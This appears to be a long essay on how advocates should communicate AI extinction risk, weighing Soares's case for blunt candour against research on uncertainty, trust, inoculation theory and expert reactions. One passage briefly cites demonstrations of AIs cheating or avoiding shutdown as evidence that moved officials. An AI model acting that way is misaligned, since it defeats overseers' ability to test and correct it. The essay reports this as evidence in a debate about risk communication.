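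The sentences Soares rejects sound more diplomatic. One speaker says everyone can agree that it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons. Another argues that AI deserves attention "Even if you think the chance of it happening is very small". A third says that companies put civilization at risk in "some unlikely but extreme cases" and should manage those risks. Soares objects to these sentences only when the speaker privately thinks the danger from superintelligence is large, so someone who worries mainly about bioweapons can honestly say the first one.

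His test is therefore whether a speaker has sincerely named the central problem and said how bad it looks to them. He explicitly doesn't ask whether they have caused as much alarm as possible. Someone who thinks the risk is 25% but says "everyone will die" would fail, as would someone who talks only about bioweapons.

A reader noticed that the recommended sentences mostly state what the speaker thinks, while the rejected ones press the listener to agree. The reader thought the first kind left people freer to make up their own minds. The recommended sentences are also easier to defend, because "I don't think humanity should be doing it" is still an honest report of an opinion even if the opinion is mistaken.

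Another reader warned against telling people to worry about a tiny chance of an enormous catastrophe. People hear such appeals all the time and have learned to ignore them, and some already believe this is the whole case for AI safety. Soares agreed that the argument does damage, and said that hardly anyone who has studied the issue thinks the danger is small. Others corrected him, citing informed sceptics who put the chance of catastrophe at around 1% or less. A speaker can truthfully say that many experts consider the risk substantial, but not that everyone who understands the subject does.

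### The evidence from endorsements

Soares's main evidence that bluntness works is the praise the book received before publication. He is open about how selective that praise was. Few celebrities replied to unsolicited emails. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, and so did most elected officials, though some praised the book privately. Nearly everyone with whom the pair had a slight personal connection, such as Ben Bernanke, responded warmly. Soares tried to keep a table of every attempt, but it "quickly devolved into chaos".

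The clearest count is for national security professionals. He thinks they approached only seven, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. This is a good result, but it comes from very few people. Even if they had been chosen at random, the true rate of strong praise could be anywhere from about 29% to 96%.

Someone involved with the book replied that the endorsements would have been surprising even if the pair had picked only the best, because authors usually can't find any like them. That seems fair. The list shows that respected people outside the field can praise a book with this thesis without feeling they are risking their reputations.

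The book's reception is much weaker evidence about style, because nobody sent a more careful version to half of these people for comparison. A book that put the risk at 25% might have attracted the same endorsers, or more of the AI researchers who declined. The endorsers had also read a whole book of argument, so a lobbyist can't infer from their reactions how people will respond to a single blunt sentence in a short meeting. And none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private had been willing to do so in public. Soares sees this as work still to do, but it also suggests that these members, whose jobs depend on winning elections, thought public bluntness would hurt them.

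### Two readings of a failed bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which Soares described as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares had advised some friends who helped draft the bill to say explicitly that AI could cause human extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent that.

One of these friends thought the veto proved Soares wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had been a little weaker. Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz had said regulation would put the United States behind China, and that J.D. Vance had said it would protect established technology companies from new competitors. To Soares, this showed that politicians saw the bill as an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry, not as a response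 to a threat of extinction. He thought a bill about annual reports had encouraged that view.

Soares admits that the veto fits both theories and so doesn't show which is right. The remarks by Cruz and Vance provide little evidence either. As he quotes them, neither mentions SB 1047, and politicians who dislike regulation might have said the same about a bill that dealt only with extinction. California would have had to try a blunter bill to test the two theories.

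A critic in the discussion asked who would have switched to supporting a stronger bill, since the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against the weak one surely would not have. Soares replied that, as far as he could remember, he had told the drafters at the time that his version would be *less* likely to pass but better for public debate. He added that this could be hindsight.

If he remembers correctly, he was asking the drafters to accept a lower chance of a modest law now in exchange for a better chance of an adequate one later, so his advice did not escape Schneider's bind, at least for this bill. The trade may have been wise. But his critic thought SB 1047 would have made an AI takeover less likely, so for people who agreed with the critic, reducing the bill's chances meant increasing the risk of a takeover.

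The two also disagreed about why politicians have since become more receptive. The critic gave nearly all the credit to AI's growing abilities. Soares said congressional staff had been surprisingly open to him as early as the summer of 2023. He thought blunt advocates and demonstrations of AIs cheating or avoiding shutdown deserved much of the credit. All of this was happening at once, so one can't tell from the change in mood which mattered most.

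The friend who had helped with the bill later said the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their idea of what people could say in Washington without seeming extreme. But the friend still wasn't sure SB 1047 should have been bolder, since an approach that worked in 2025 might not have worked two years earlier.

### Obvious to whom?

Buck Shlegeris agreed with Soares that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed. He thought a confident speaker shows that they will be fine however the listener responds, which helps the listener relax and state their real objections.

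Shlegeris thought it was a mistake, though, to treat a claim as obvious when the audience doesn't find it so. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, is an ideologue, or has no idea how many people disagree. It also becomes harder for them to say that the claim isn't obvious to them and ask for reasons. Shlegeris tries to show which of his claims he considers easier to accept. For example, "AI is a huge deal" needs less defence than the claim that an AI might want to take people's possessions. He learned this partly from a blogger who criticised one of his talks for presenting strange beliefs as though they were obvious.

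Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to fake certainty. He was worried about people who know the field's internal arguments too well. When an official asks how bad things look, he said, they think about whether the risk is 25% or 90% and answer hesitantly. They forget that they are quite sure of something simpler, that companies are recklessly trying to build a superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing. Shlegeris doubted that this happens much, and said he didn't know anyone who sounded unsure in front of officials for that reason. Neither offered more than personal experience.

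Another commenter strongly agreed with Soares about candour but rejected the title of his book. The commenter suggested that the "obvious and sensible" position could be that AI poses a real threat to humanity's survival and that society should be doing more about it. Anyone who speaks about the risk should find a claim they are prepared to defend and state it without embarrassment.

This seems the best way to combine the two pieces of advice. A speaker can make a modest claim with complete confidence, and can say calmly that they don't know how things will turn out. So an incrementalist can follow nearly all of Soares's advice on how to speak without moving closer to his estimate of the risk.

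### Do hedges cost trust?

Schneider's bind exists only if admitting doubt makes a speaker less effective. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They gave 1,122 people a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of a range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty about the estimate and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

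These were facts about the past or present, whereas claims about AI risk are forecasts. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) came closer in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They showed 2,309 British adults either an estimate of the past week's COVID-19 deaths or a forecast for the week ahead. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, with a wide range of 371 to 1,081. The table gives average ratings out of seven.

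| | No doubt stated | Range | Vague statement of doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the number, 2020 | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers, 2020 | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |
| Trust in the number, 2023 | 4.12 | 4.23 | 3.76 |

The vague statement clearly reduced trust in the numbers. The range had no detectable effect on trust in either experiment, and its effect was no worse for forecasts than for current figures. Participants trusted the people who had produced the COVID-19 figures about equally, whichever version they read.

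In larger samples, giving a range does slightly lower trust in the number. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled four experiments, the drop was 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the vague statement. The range barely affected trust in the source. They also ran a trial on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw the unemployment rate with or without a range, and found no detectable loss of trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

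Another experiment by Kerr and colleagues is perhaps the closest in form to a claim about AI risk. They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care, and gave some of them a range of 10% to 34%. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven and didn't detectably change trust in its source. So a speaker can give a wide range for a frightening risk and lose very little trust. However, the hospital figure came from counting patients, and there is no comparable count behind an estimate of extinction risk.

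Very short hedges, as in "an estimated 116,000" or "around 101,000", did not make readers think the numbers were any less certain than the same numbers without a hedge. A writer who adds one may feel more honest without having conveyed any doubt.

Other research mostly agrees that stating doubts does little harm to a speaker's reputation. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust, and 23 of those studies found no effect in either direction. One exception is an earlier study, mentioned by Kerr and colleagues, in which giving a range for future COVID-19 deaths reduced general trust in scientists.

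The results of the British experiments undermine one excuse for overstating the risk, which is that the public will stop trusting anyone who gives odds. They don't test what Soares says about shame, because the participants read a few lines of text and never met a speaker who looked embarrassed or assured.

### When experts disagree

Stating some kinds of doubt seems to do more harm than stating others. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sorted 68 experiments, with 38,947 participants in total, by the kind of doubt each one tested. The AI examples below are invented.

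| Kind of doubt | Example | Usual effect on belief, trust or intentions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A number or range | "I'd put the chance at 10 to 50 percent." | Positive or none |
| A known gap in knowledge | "Nobody can yet check what goals an AI has learned." | Mixed |
| The chance that science will change its mind | "This is our best understanding today." | Mixed, with few studies |
| Disagreement among experts | "Leading researchers disagree about whether this could happen." | Negative or none |

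Some results don't fit this pattern. In one study the review lists, giving a range made the source seem less expert, and in another, disagreement improved people's view of the state of the science. Many of the experiments were also small. A larger one, *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019), tested all four kinds of doubt on a national sample of 2,247 Americans. Only disagreement did any harm, and only on climate change. It made no difference for food labelling or dangerous machinery.

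*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), a newer analysis of 43 articles, found very small effects all round. Disagreement lowered people's attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations. Technical uncertainty, the kind that numbers and ranges express, lowered them by 0.15, which contradicts the earlier review. Neither affected how credible people found the message. If that is right, a range may make a claim slightly less persuasive without making its author seem less trustworthy. A speaker who is uncertain shouldn't mind that loss much, because the extra people a bolder claim persuades would end up surer than the speaker is.

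Disagreement among experts is awkward for AI safety communicators, because leaving it out would mislead people. A speaker could say that some informed people put the chance of catastrophe below 1% and others above 90%. It is unclear whether an audience would hear that as a range, which seems fairly harmless, or as a quarrel, which may do harm.

Soares suggests treating scientists' disagreement about the risk as part of the danger. If they can build something this powerful but can't agree on whether it will kill them, he argues, they don't understand it well enough to continue. The argument is sensible, and a listener can grasp it without knowing who is right. But it doesn't show that the pessimists are right, and a careful speaker would say so.

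### A speaker who puts the risk at 25%

Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will kill everyone. If she announces that it *will* kill everyone, she is saying something she thinks is probably false. If she says only that AI "raises serious safety questions", nobody will guess what she is afraid of. She could instead say:

> I think there's about a one-in-four chance that the AI these companies are trying to build will kill everyone. That's my judgement, not a measurement, and I think it's far too big a risk to take.

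This is plain enough to satisfy Soares, since it names the danger and how bad she thinks it is. It includes a number, which fared better than vague doubt in the experiments. It also follows Schneider's advice to say where the number comes from and to keep the odds separate from the decision. The last few words matter too, because people can't tell from a bare number how to feel about it, which may be why Hubinger's estimate struck Wennerberg as trivia.

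The sentence is also calibrated. People are well calibrated when their confidence matches how often they are right, so about a quarter of the things they call 25% likely should happen. No one can check calibration for extinction, which happens at most once, but listeners can check it for her smaller predictions. If she had stated those as certainties too, they would notice how often she was wrong.

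Some of the sentences Soares recommends are open to her as well, including the one that sounds most extreme. Suppose heart disease would otherwise kill one listener in five, which is roughly its share of deaths in the United States. If there is a 25% chance that AI kills everyone before that can happen, the chance of dying from heart disease falls to

0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, or 15%.

AI would then be each listener's most likely cause of death, as it would be at any risk above about 17%. But many people would probably hear "most likely cause of death" as "you will probably die of this", which she doesn't believe, so she should give the number as well.

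Her total may also hide a more alarming belief. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that governments will step in and reduce the risk to 10%, and that otherwise it will be 60%. Her overall estimate is

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25, or 25%.

Soares says that people whose optimism depends on humanity changing course should still tell their audience what they expect to happen if it doesn't. On that advice, she would say that she thinks everyone will probably die if the companies carry on as they are. She would be honest in giving either figure, but the 60% is more useful to a legislator, because legislators are among the people she is counting on to step in.

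The speaker at 25% may still be unsure what to ask for. One participant in the LessWrong discussion, arguing from the 25% view, refused to say simply that AI development was ridiculous and should stop, because some ways of stopping it could make things much worse. The participant gave the example of Iranian leftists who had confidently demanded an end to the Shah's rule without knowing what would replace it. Someone replied that many people in AI safety do wish AI development would all stop, but leave that out and tell outsiders that stopping is naive. The first participant admitted to sometimes doing this, and now tries to say more often that people obviously shouldn't be building it. The speaker at 25% could likewise say that she wishes nobody were building a superintelligence, but doesn't yet know which kind of ban would make people safer.

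## Whether a weak version makes people resist a better one

Many communicators fear that people who hear the risk explained badly will dismiss the whole subject before another speaker can explain it better. If they are right, the harm per wrong idea in the earlier example of the video and the talk could be large.

Rationalists call this "idea inoculation", a phrase the writer Duncan Sabien popularised among them in 2017. He combined it with "inferential distance", the number of steps between what a listener already believes and the idea a speaker is explaining. When an idea is many steps away, a quick explanation tends to leave the listener with a garbled version. The next time the idea comes up, the listener mistakes it for the garbled version and rejects it, or loses interest because it seems familiar.

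Alexander had described something similar three years earlier in *The Cowpox of Doubt* (2014), named after the mild disease that protects people from smallpox. He imagines a Christian who hears that Jesus was copied from the god Mithras, opens a history book, and finds that this isn't true. The Christian decides that atheists believe stupid things and is more sceptical of the next atheist, whose argument may be much better. Alexander worried mainly that people who debunk homeopathy and moon-landing conspiracy theories for fun come to think false beliefs are always obvious, which makes them worse at doubting their own. He presented no experiments on either point.

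Some people think AI risk already has this problem. The scientist Michael Nielsen believes that many people have mistakenly dismissed the risk to humanity's existence altogether because they find a rogue AI implausible. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the more basic danger is the power superintelligence would provide, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies. But the version he thinks puts people off is close to the one MIRI considers most important. So communicators who want to protect the public from weak versions would first have to agree on which versions are weak.

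People who seem resistant may also just not have heard the better argument. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* reports interviews from 2022 with 22 effective altruists who doubted the risk. The interviewer had noticed in casual conversations that some sceptics relied on objections that had been convincingly answered, but had never come across the answers and had stopped thinking about the question. Perhaps a poor early explanation had put them off, but they might also have changed their minds if somebody had sent them an article with the answers.

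### What psychologists mean by inoculation

According to the nonprofit ProSocial World (2022), the social psychologist William McGuire developed the psychological theory in response to reports that enemy troops had "brainwashed" American soldiers during the Korean War. He thought the soldiers were vulnerable because they had never practised defending their beliefs.

McGuire and Papageorgis (1961) tested this idea in *The Relative Efficacy of Various Types of Prior Belief-Defense in Producing Immunity Against Persuasion*. They chose beliefs that almost everyone held and hardly anyone had questioned, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some students read arguments for a belief, while others read arguments against it with refutations. When the students later read a strong attack on the belief, those who had read the refutations held on to it much better.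 Banas and Rains (2010) combined 54 tests of the theory in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* and found that inoculation protected beliefs better than either supporting arguments or no message at all.

In these experiments, people already hold a belief, and the person who gives them a weakened attack on it wants to protect that belief. An advocate who argues badly for AI risk is instead trying to persuade people that the risk is real.

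| | Laboratory inoculation | Poor argument from an advocate | Mocking rebuttal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing belief | For example, that scientists agree about climate change | That AI won't kill everyone | That AI won't kill everyone |
| What the speaker wants | To protect the belief | To change the belief | To protect the belief |
| Warns that others will try to mislead the listener | Yes | Usually not | Often |
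| Refutes the argument | Yes | Not unless the listener does it | Yes |

The mocking rebuttal is much closer to what psychologists have tested. When Paris Marx tells an audience that stories of an AI apocalypse are hype for technology companies, the audience gets both a warning and a reason to reject the stories. Most people have also never had to defend the belief that AI won't kill everyone, which makes it similar to the belief about brushing teeth. Inoculation theory therefore gives AI safety communicators more reason to worry about opponents who mock the risk than about allies who explain it badly, although a bad explanation may give opponents something to mock.

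A poor argument could work like an inoculation if the listener supplies the missing parts, as Alexander's Christian did by checking a history book. Josh Compton, who studies inoculation at Dartmouth, notes that encountering arguments against a belief can make it feel vulnerable, even without an explicit warning. Some inoculation experiments also ask people to produce part of the material themselves. A listener who spots the flaw in a bad argument about AI is doing something similar, so people who are good at finding flaws may be the most likely to become resistant. Someone who doesn't notice the flaw has no counterargument to build resistance with, and may believe the argument.

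Even a proper inoculation doesn't always make people harder to persuade. In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, Chun, Durbin and colleagues gave half of 3,007 American adults an article about the tobacco industry's use of "fake experts". The article warned that others were using the same tactic to mislead the public about climate change and genetically modified food. The other half read about an airline. Everyone then rated how likely they were to click on a set of headlines, and read a misleading article about either climate change or genetically modified food.

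The warning made people less inclined to click on headlines that quoted unreliable experts, but no more inclined to click on reliable ones. It also made their beliefs about climate change more accurate. However, the researchers found no evidence that it reduced the effect of the misleading article on people who read it. If mockery of AI warnings works the same way, it will stop some people from opening the next article about extinction, but those who do open it will be about as persuadable as before. This comparison is very uncertain, because the participants only said what they would click on, and the warning was about fake experts, whereas many of the people who warn about AI are real experts.

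### How quickly the resistance fades

Banas and Rains found that inoculation was about as strong after a moderate delay as immediately, but had begun to fade after two weeks. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) measured the decline more closely, testing a text, a game and several videos in experiments with 11,759 people.

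The text was about climate change. People who read a misleading petition lowered their estimate of the share of climate scientists who accept human-caused warming from 84% to 80%. People who read an inoculation message before the petition raised theirs from 85% to 92%, probably in part because the message told them about the consensus. In the game, players learned how fake news works by spreading it themselves. The table gives the effects of the text and the game in standard deviations, compared with people who hadn't been inoculated.

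| | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24, which could be chance | No clear effect |

The text lost about half of its effect within eight days. Even the 0.28 is uncertain, because it passed the researchers' planned test but a second analysis gave only weak support for it. The effect of a video lasted longer and was still clear after 30 days in the last experiment, according to Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, a summary of the research for animal advocates. But up to 60% of participants had dropped out of one of the studies by then, so the late measurements are less reliable than the early ones.

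How much of the message people remembered best predicted how well they later resisted misinformation, so reminders helped in some cases. A short video that repeated how to spot manipulation preserved the full effect for 30 days, while repeating the original video, or only its warning, preserved about 86% of it.

The experiments are fairly reassuring about someone who watched one silly video about killer robots last spring. That person has probably forgotten the details and their objections to them. The results are less reassuring about people who see jokes about AI doom every week, since each joke may act as a reminder. The experiments also don't show how long a general impression lasts, so a person might forget every argument in the video and still think that people who worry about AI are cranks.

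### Three kinds of damage

People who worry about idea inoculation often confuse three effects. A weak argument could make listeners believe the claim less than before, respond less to later arguments even if they hear them out, or refuse to listen at all.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI threatens human survival. She then hears a famous advocate give a weak argument for the danger. If the danger were real, she reasons, such a person would probably have something better to say, so she would expect an argument this weak only 30% of the time. If it weren't real, she would expect one 90% of the time. Bayes's rule, the standard way of revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives her new odds:

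new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing this if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one third, gives odds of 1 to 27, which is a probability of about 3.6%.

Later she hears a good argument, one she would be five times as likely to hear if the danger were real as if it weren't (a likelihood ratio of five). How strongly she then believes in the danger depends on how the weak argument affected her.

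| What happened first | Likelihood ratio of the good argument | Belief afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No weak argument | 5 | 36% |
| The weak argument lowered her belief | 5 | 16% |
| It also made her respond less | 2 | 7% |
| It made her stop listening | She never hears it | 3.6% |

More good arguments can repair some of this damage. If they are independent and equally strong, a second one raises the listener who was at 16% up to 48%, above the 36% she would have reached without the weak argument. The listener who responds less needs four good arguments to get past 36%, and further arguments will not move the listener who has stopped paying attention.

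A reasonable person would revise her opinion in the same way, so the lower starting belief isn't a sign of stubbornness. She would end up at 16% even if she heard the good argument first, because the order of multiplication makes no difference. This effect therefore gives communicators no special reason to worry about first impressions. The fear that a weak *first* version does lasting harm depends on one of the other two effects, a weaker response or a refusal to listen.

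The example also shows that it matters who makes the weak argument. Suppose the listener hears it from a stranger on a bus. She would expect a stranger's argument to be that weak 85% of the time if the danger were real and 90% of the time if it weren't, so her belief in the danger falls only from 10% to 9.5%. The drop is small because most strangers argue badly for true claims as well as false ones. This suggests that enthusiastic beginners do less harm than communicators fear, while a bestselling book or a well-known spokesperson can do more, because listeners assume they are hearing the best case available.

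Real people sometimes lower their beliefs for worse reasons. In *When Good Evidence Goes Bad* (2011), the psychologists Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman reported that hearing a weak argument for a claim can make people believe it less, which they called the weak evidence effect. Participants thought public policies were less likely to achieve a result after reading one weak reason why they might than after reading none, although others judged that the reason supported the prediction. A similar weak reason made people less willing to bet on the outcome of the 2010 congressional elections.

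The participants don't seem to have reasoned like the listener in the example. One experiment tested whether they took a weak reason as a sign that no better one existed, and ruled this out. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman concluded that people concentrate on the reason in front of them and forget to consider others. Similarly, someone who has just heard a story about one far-fetched route to an AI takeover could easily judge the danger by that route alone. A speaker could guard against this by briefly naming two or three other routes, much as Yudkowsky and Soares give several versions of what the chatbot Mink might want.

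Experiments on the weak evidence effect give good evidence that a weak argument can immediately lower belief in the claim it supports, at least on subjects other than AI risk. But the experiments didn't follow the weak argument with a strong one, so they don't show that people become harder to persuade.

### "Even if the chance is tiny"

The argument most likely to make people stop listening may be that they should worry about a small chance of an enormous loss. By this reasoning, a 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people amounts, on average, to 80 million deaths, which is more than enough to justify some effort at prevention.

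*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a careful version of this argument. It starts from the claims that humanity will eventually build a superintelligence and that nobody can be sure this is more than a decade away, so a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it happens soon. The writer wants to know whether other philosophers who confidently dismiss the risk think it isn't serious or think people should ignore it even though it is. He considers both positions unreasonable.

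Philosophers may enjoy that question, but other audiences often react badly to this kind of argument. The reader who warned against it in the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* quoted Jeremy Gillen, who thinks people don't have time to work out the probabilities in each case, so they adopt a rule of thumb for ignoring all such arguments. The reader compared this to people's instinct against "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over your wallet.

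The rule of thumb is sensible. If someone hears fifty such warnings a year and needs twenty hours to judge each one properly, checking them all would take 1,000 hours, about half of a full-time working year. Nearly all the warnings would turn out to be false alarms, so it's reasonable to demand some other sign that a warning is worth the time. An appeal based only on the size of the loss provides no such sign, because anyone can imagine an enormous loss.

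The same reader had often seen commenters on Substack, a newsletter platform, treat the low-probability pitch as a dishonest rhetorical trick. Another reader had seen similar comments on Hacker News, a technology forum, but thought the commenters mainly wanted to attack effective altruism and used the pitch because it was a convenient target. If so, the pitch didn't cause their hostility, though it did give them something to quote. Neither reader counted the comments or knew what the commenters had believed before they heard the pitch.

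The pitch can also mislead listeners about how likely the speaker thinks the risk is. People who think their house is on fire don't begin by arguing that even unlikely fires are worth worrying about. So when a speaker who puts the risk at 25% says "even if the chance is tiny", listeners may reasonably conclude that the speaker thinks it *is* tiny. A speaker who puts the risk at 1% can avoid the problem by giving the number and an everyday comparison, such as that hardly anyone would board a plane with a one-in-a-hundred chance of crashing. Listeners can understand that comparison without a theory about enormous losses.

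Some people reject an argument even when they can't find anything wrong with it, so better arguments won't persuade everyone. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who wrote an elaborate false history of the ancient world, and finding him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Such an experience teaches people that feeling convinced means very little when the other person has spent a lifetime perfecting the case. A listener who says "I can't explain why you're wrong, but I don't believe you" may have heard an excellent argument for AI risk. They might respond better to evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker's cleverness, such as an AI's behaviour in a test or a warning from someone with a clear interest in denying the danger.

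### What opinion polls can show

Public concern about AI rose readily despite decades of films about killer robots, though it should have been harder to raise if crude warnings had made most people immune to better ones. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), the Pew Research Center reported that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Nearly all of the increase came between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023, just after ChatGPT became popular and while warnings of extinction were first getting wide coverage.

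Other evidence suggests that people remain open to argument. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, by someone who has done academic research on cognitive biases, examines why Americans became so divided over climate change. He doubts that the main cause was a backfire effect, in which arguments push people further from a conclusion. That seems to happen only in some situations, perhaps mostly among people who enjoy inventing counterarguments. He considers this good news for AI, because it means that data and arguments can persuade people. He is more worried that opinion about AI will split along party lines, and that people might then reject a good argument because of who makes it.

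Polls can rule out the idea that crude warnings have made nearly everyone resistant to better arguments, but they can't detect resistance in a smaller group. Suppose a blunt video reaches 1,000 people who aren't worried about AI. It alarms 100 of them and makes another 30 decide never to listen to the subject again. A poll would count the 100 as newly concerned and the 30 as still unconcerned, so the video would look like a pure success. The loss would appear only if a better argument later reached those 30 and had no effect.

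A rising trend also doesn't show what would have happened with better messages. Between 2021 and 2025, AI became much more capable, and millions of people began to use it at work. Concern might have risen to 60% with more careful warnings, or only to 45% without any blunt ones. Pew's question is broad too, so someone worried about losing a job or about fake videos counts as concerned even if they think talk of extinction is ridiculous.

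People who tell a pollster they are concerned may also be unwilling to act. Noah Wilson, who wants the AI safety community to put more effort into the media, complains that public concern isn't turning into serious discussion or pressure on politicians. He points out that the press covered the fight over OpenAI's leadership mainly as a corporate drama, not as a story about the risks of AI. The public's inaction could be a sign that people have grown tired of bad arguments, but they could also be worried and not know what to do.

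To measure resistance directly, researchers would need to control which version people hear first. They could randomly assign people to hear a weak case for AI risk, a strong one, or an unrelated talk, then invite everyone back two weeks later to hear a strong case. If the people who had heard the weak case started lower but moved just as far, measured by the change in their odds, the first talk would have lowered their belief without making them resist the better case. If they moved less, communicators would have good reason to fear a weak first version. The researchers would also need to count how many people in each group came back, because anyone who had decided to stop listening probably wouldn't.

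## Whether bold claims discredit the field

Even if a crude message leaves the public willing to listen, it may make experts respect the field less. It may also damage public trust years later if the disaster doesn't come when people expected it. These problems can occur separately, since researchers may be annoyed by a claim that turns out to be true or impressed by a polite forecast that turns out to be wrong.

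### How experts react

In 2023, a LessWrong user asked how anyone could get Yudkowsky to see the harm he was doing. When a commenter asked what the harm was, the user answered that Yudkowsky was "burning respectability" needed by the people making progress on the problems he worried about. The user thought Yudkowsky misjudged how his sentences would sound to people who slightly misunderstood them, then blamed those people for misunderstanding. Another reader cited his interviews with the podcasters Lex Fridman and Dwarkesh Patel, and thought both hosts had ended up confused and put off.

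These are impressions, and the first user later admitted that the original post was vague. Stronger evidence would be a case where something Yudkowsky said led a researcher to lose a grant or an official to cancel a meeting.

In his otherwise friendly review of the book, Shlegeris says he doesn't love the idea of Yudkowsky and Soares representing AI safety to the public. He thinks their arguments often fail to persuade informed people, partly because the arguments have gaps and partly because the two know little about experiments on current AI systems. As a result, he says, they sometimes "come across as blowhards to ML [machine learning] researchers". He isn't sure whether their growing fame would be good or bad, because that depends on whom they displace.

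Softer language would solve only part of this problem. A researcher who thinks Yudkowsky has ignored the evidence won't respect him much more for adding "probably". Yudkowsky would earn more respect by learning more about current systems or answering more objections.

A bold thesis can also lead sympathetic experts to disagree in public. Will MacAskill posted a short review of the book on X, where it got more than 100,000 views. He called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important", but criticised the book's arguments and proposals. Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI, took him to mean that work on making AI safe was going well and the leading companies were sensible. Shlegeris told Bensinger that this was a misreading. As far as Shlegeris knew, MacAskill put the chance of a takeover at about 5%, considered that far too high a risk, and thought the companies were reckless.

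Bensinger accepted the correction but expected most readers to make the same mistake, since the review hardly mentioned what MacAskill and MIRI agreed on. Shlegeris replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to emphasise a claim that he and MacAskill reject, even though weaker claims would be enough to decide what people should do. Both points seem right. MacAskill could have added a sentence about the common ground, but he would have had less to dispute if the book had argued for a weaker claim.

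A bold claim can also make endorsements from respected people more valuable. Bensinger argues that praise from well-known people has more effect on the cover of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* than it would on a book called something like *The AI Crucible*. Readers expect serious people to endorse a book with a mild title, so they learn little from such an endorsement.

### Amodei's complaint

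Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believes that bold claims have already done political damage. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI published in January 2026 (Kahn, 2026), he recalls that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensationalist social media accounts. He says they put people off with language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2025 the opportunities of AI, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions.

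Amodei is probably right that some politicians lost interest in the risks, but he gives no evidence that sensational warnings were the reason. AI had also become a very profitable industry, and many politicians feared that regulation would help China. Public concern doesn't seem to have faded in the same way. In Pew's surveys, it rose during the period he describes and was still high in 2025. Eight months after his essay, Coxon's blunt warning reached a very large audience, and one of Amodei's senior colleagues publicly agreed with it. This doesn't rule out a backlash among politicians, but the subject had clearly not become too embarrassing to discuss.

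Amodei's long essay is deliberately vivid. He opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, then asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appear in one country. He says a competent security official might call this the most serious threat in a century, "possibly ever", and that he hopes to "jolt people awake". But he also tells readers that nothing in the essay "is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood".

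He also objects to the argument behind the boldest claims. He thinks pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for "definitive proof", and that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories about AI turn out to be wrong. An engineer who agreed with him would be unimpressed by the book no matter how modestly Yudkowsky and Soares had written it.

### Did he attack a strawman?

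Bensinger says Amodei's essay begins with "a tirade full of strawmen" of what seems to be Yudkowsky and Soares's position. Amodei defines "doomerism" partly as the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling. Yudkowsky and Soares don't hold that belief, since they have proposed a treaty to prevent doom.

If Amodei meant them, Bensinger's complaint about inevitability is fair. But Amodei names nobody, and he may have meant other people on social media. Bensinger also objects to the lack of names, because readers who don't know whom Amodei means can't check whether he described them accurately.

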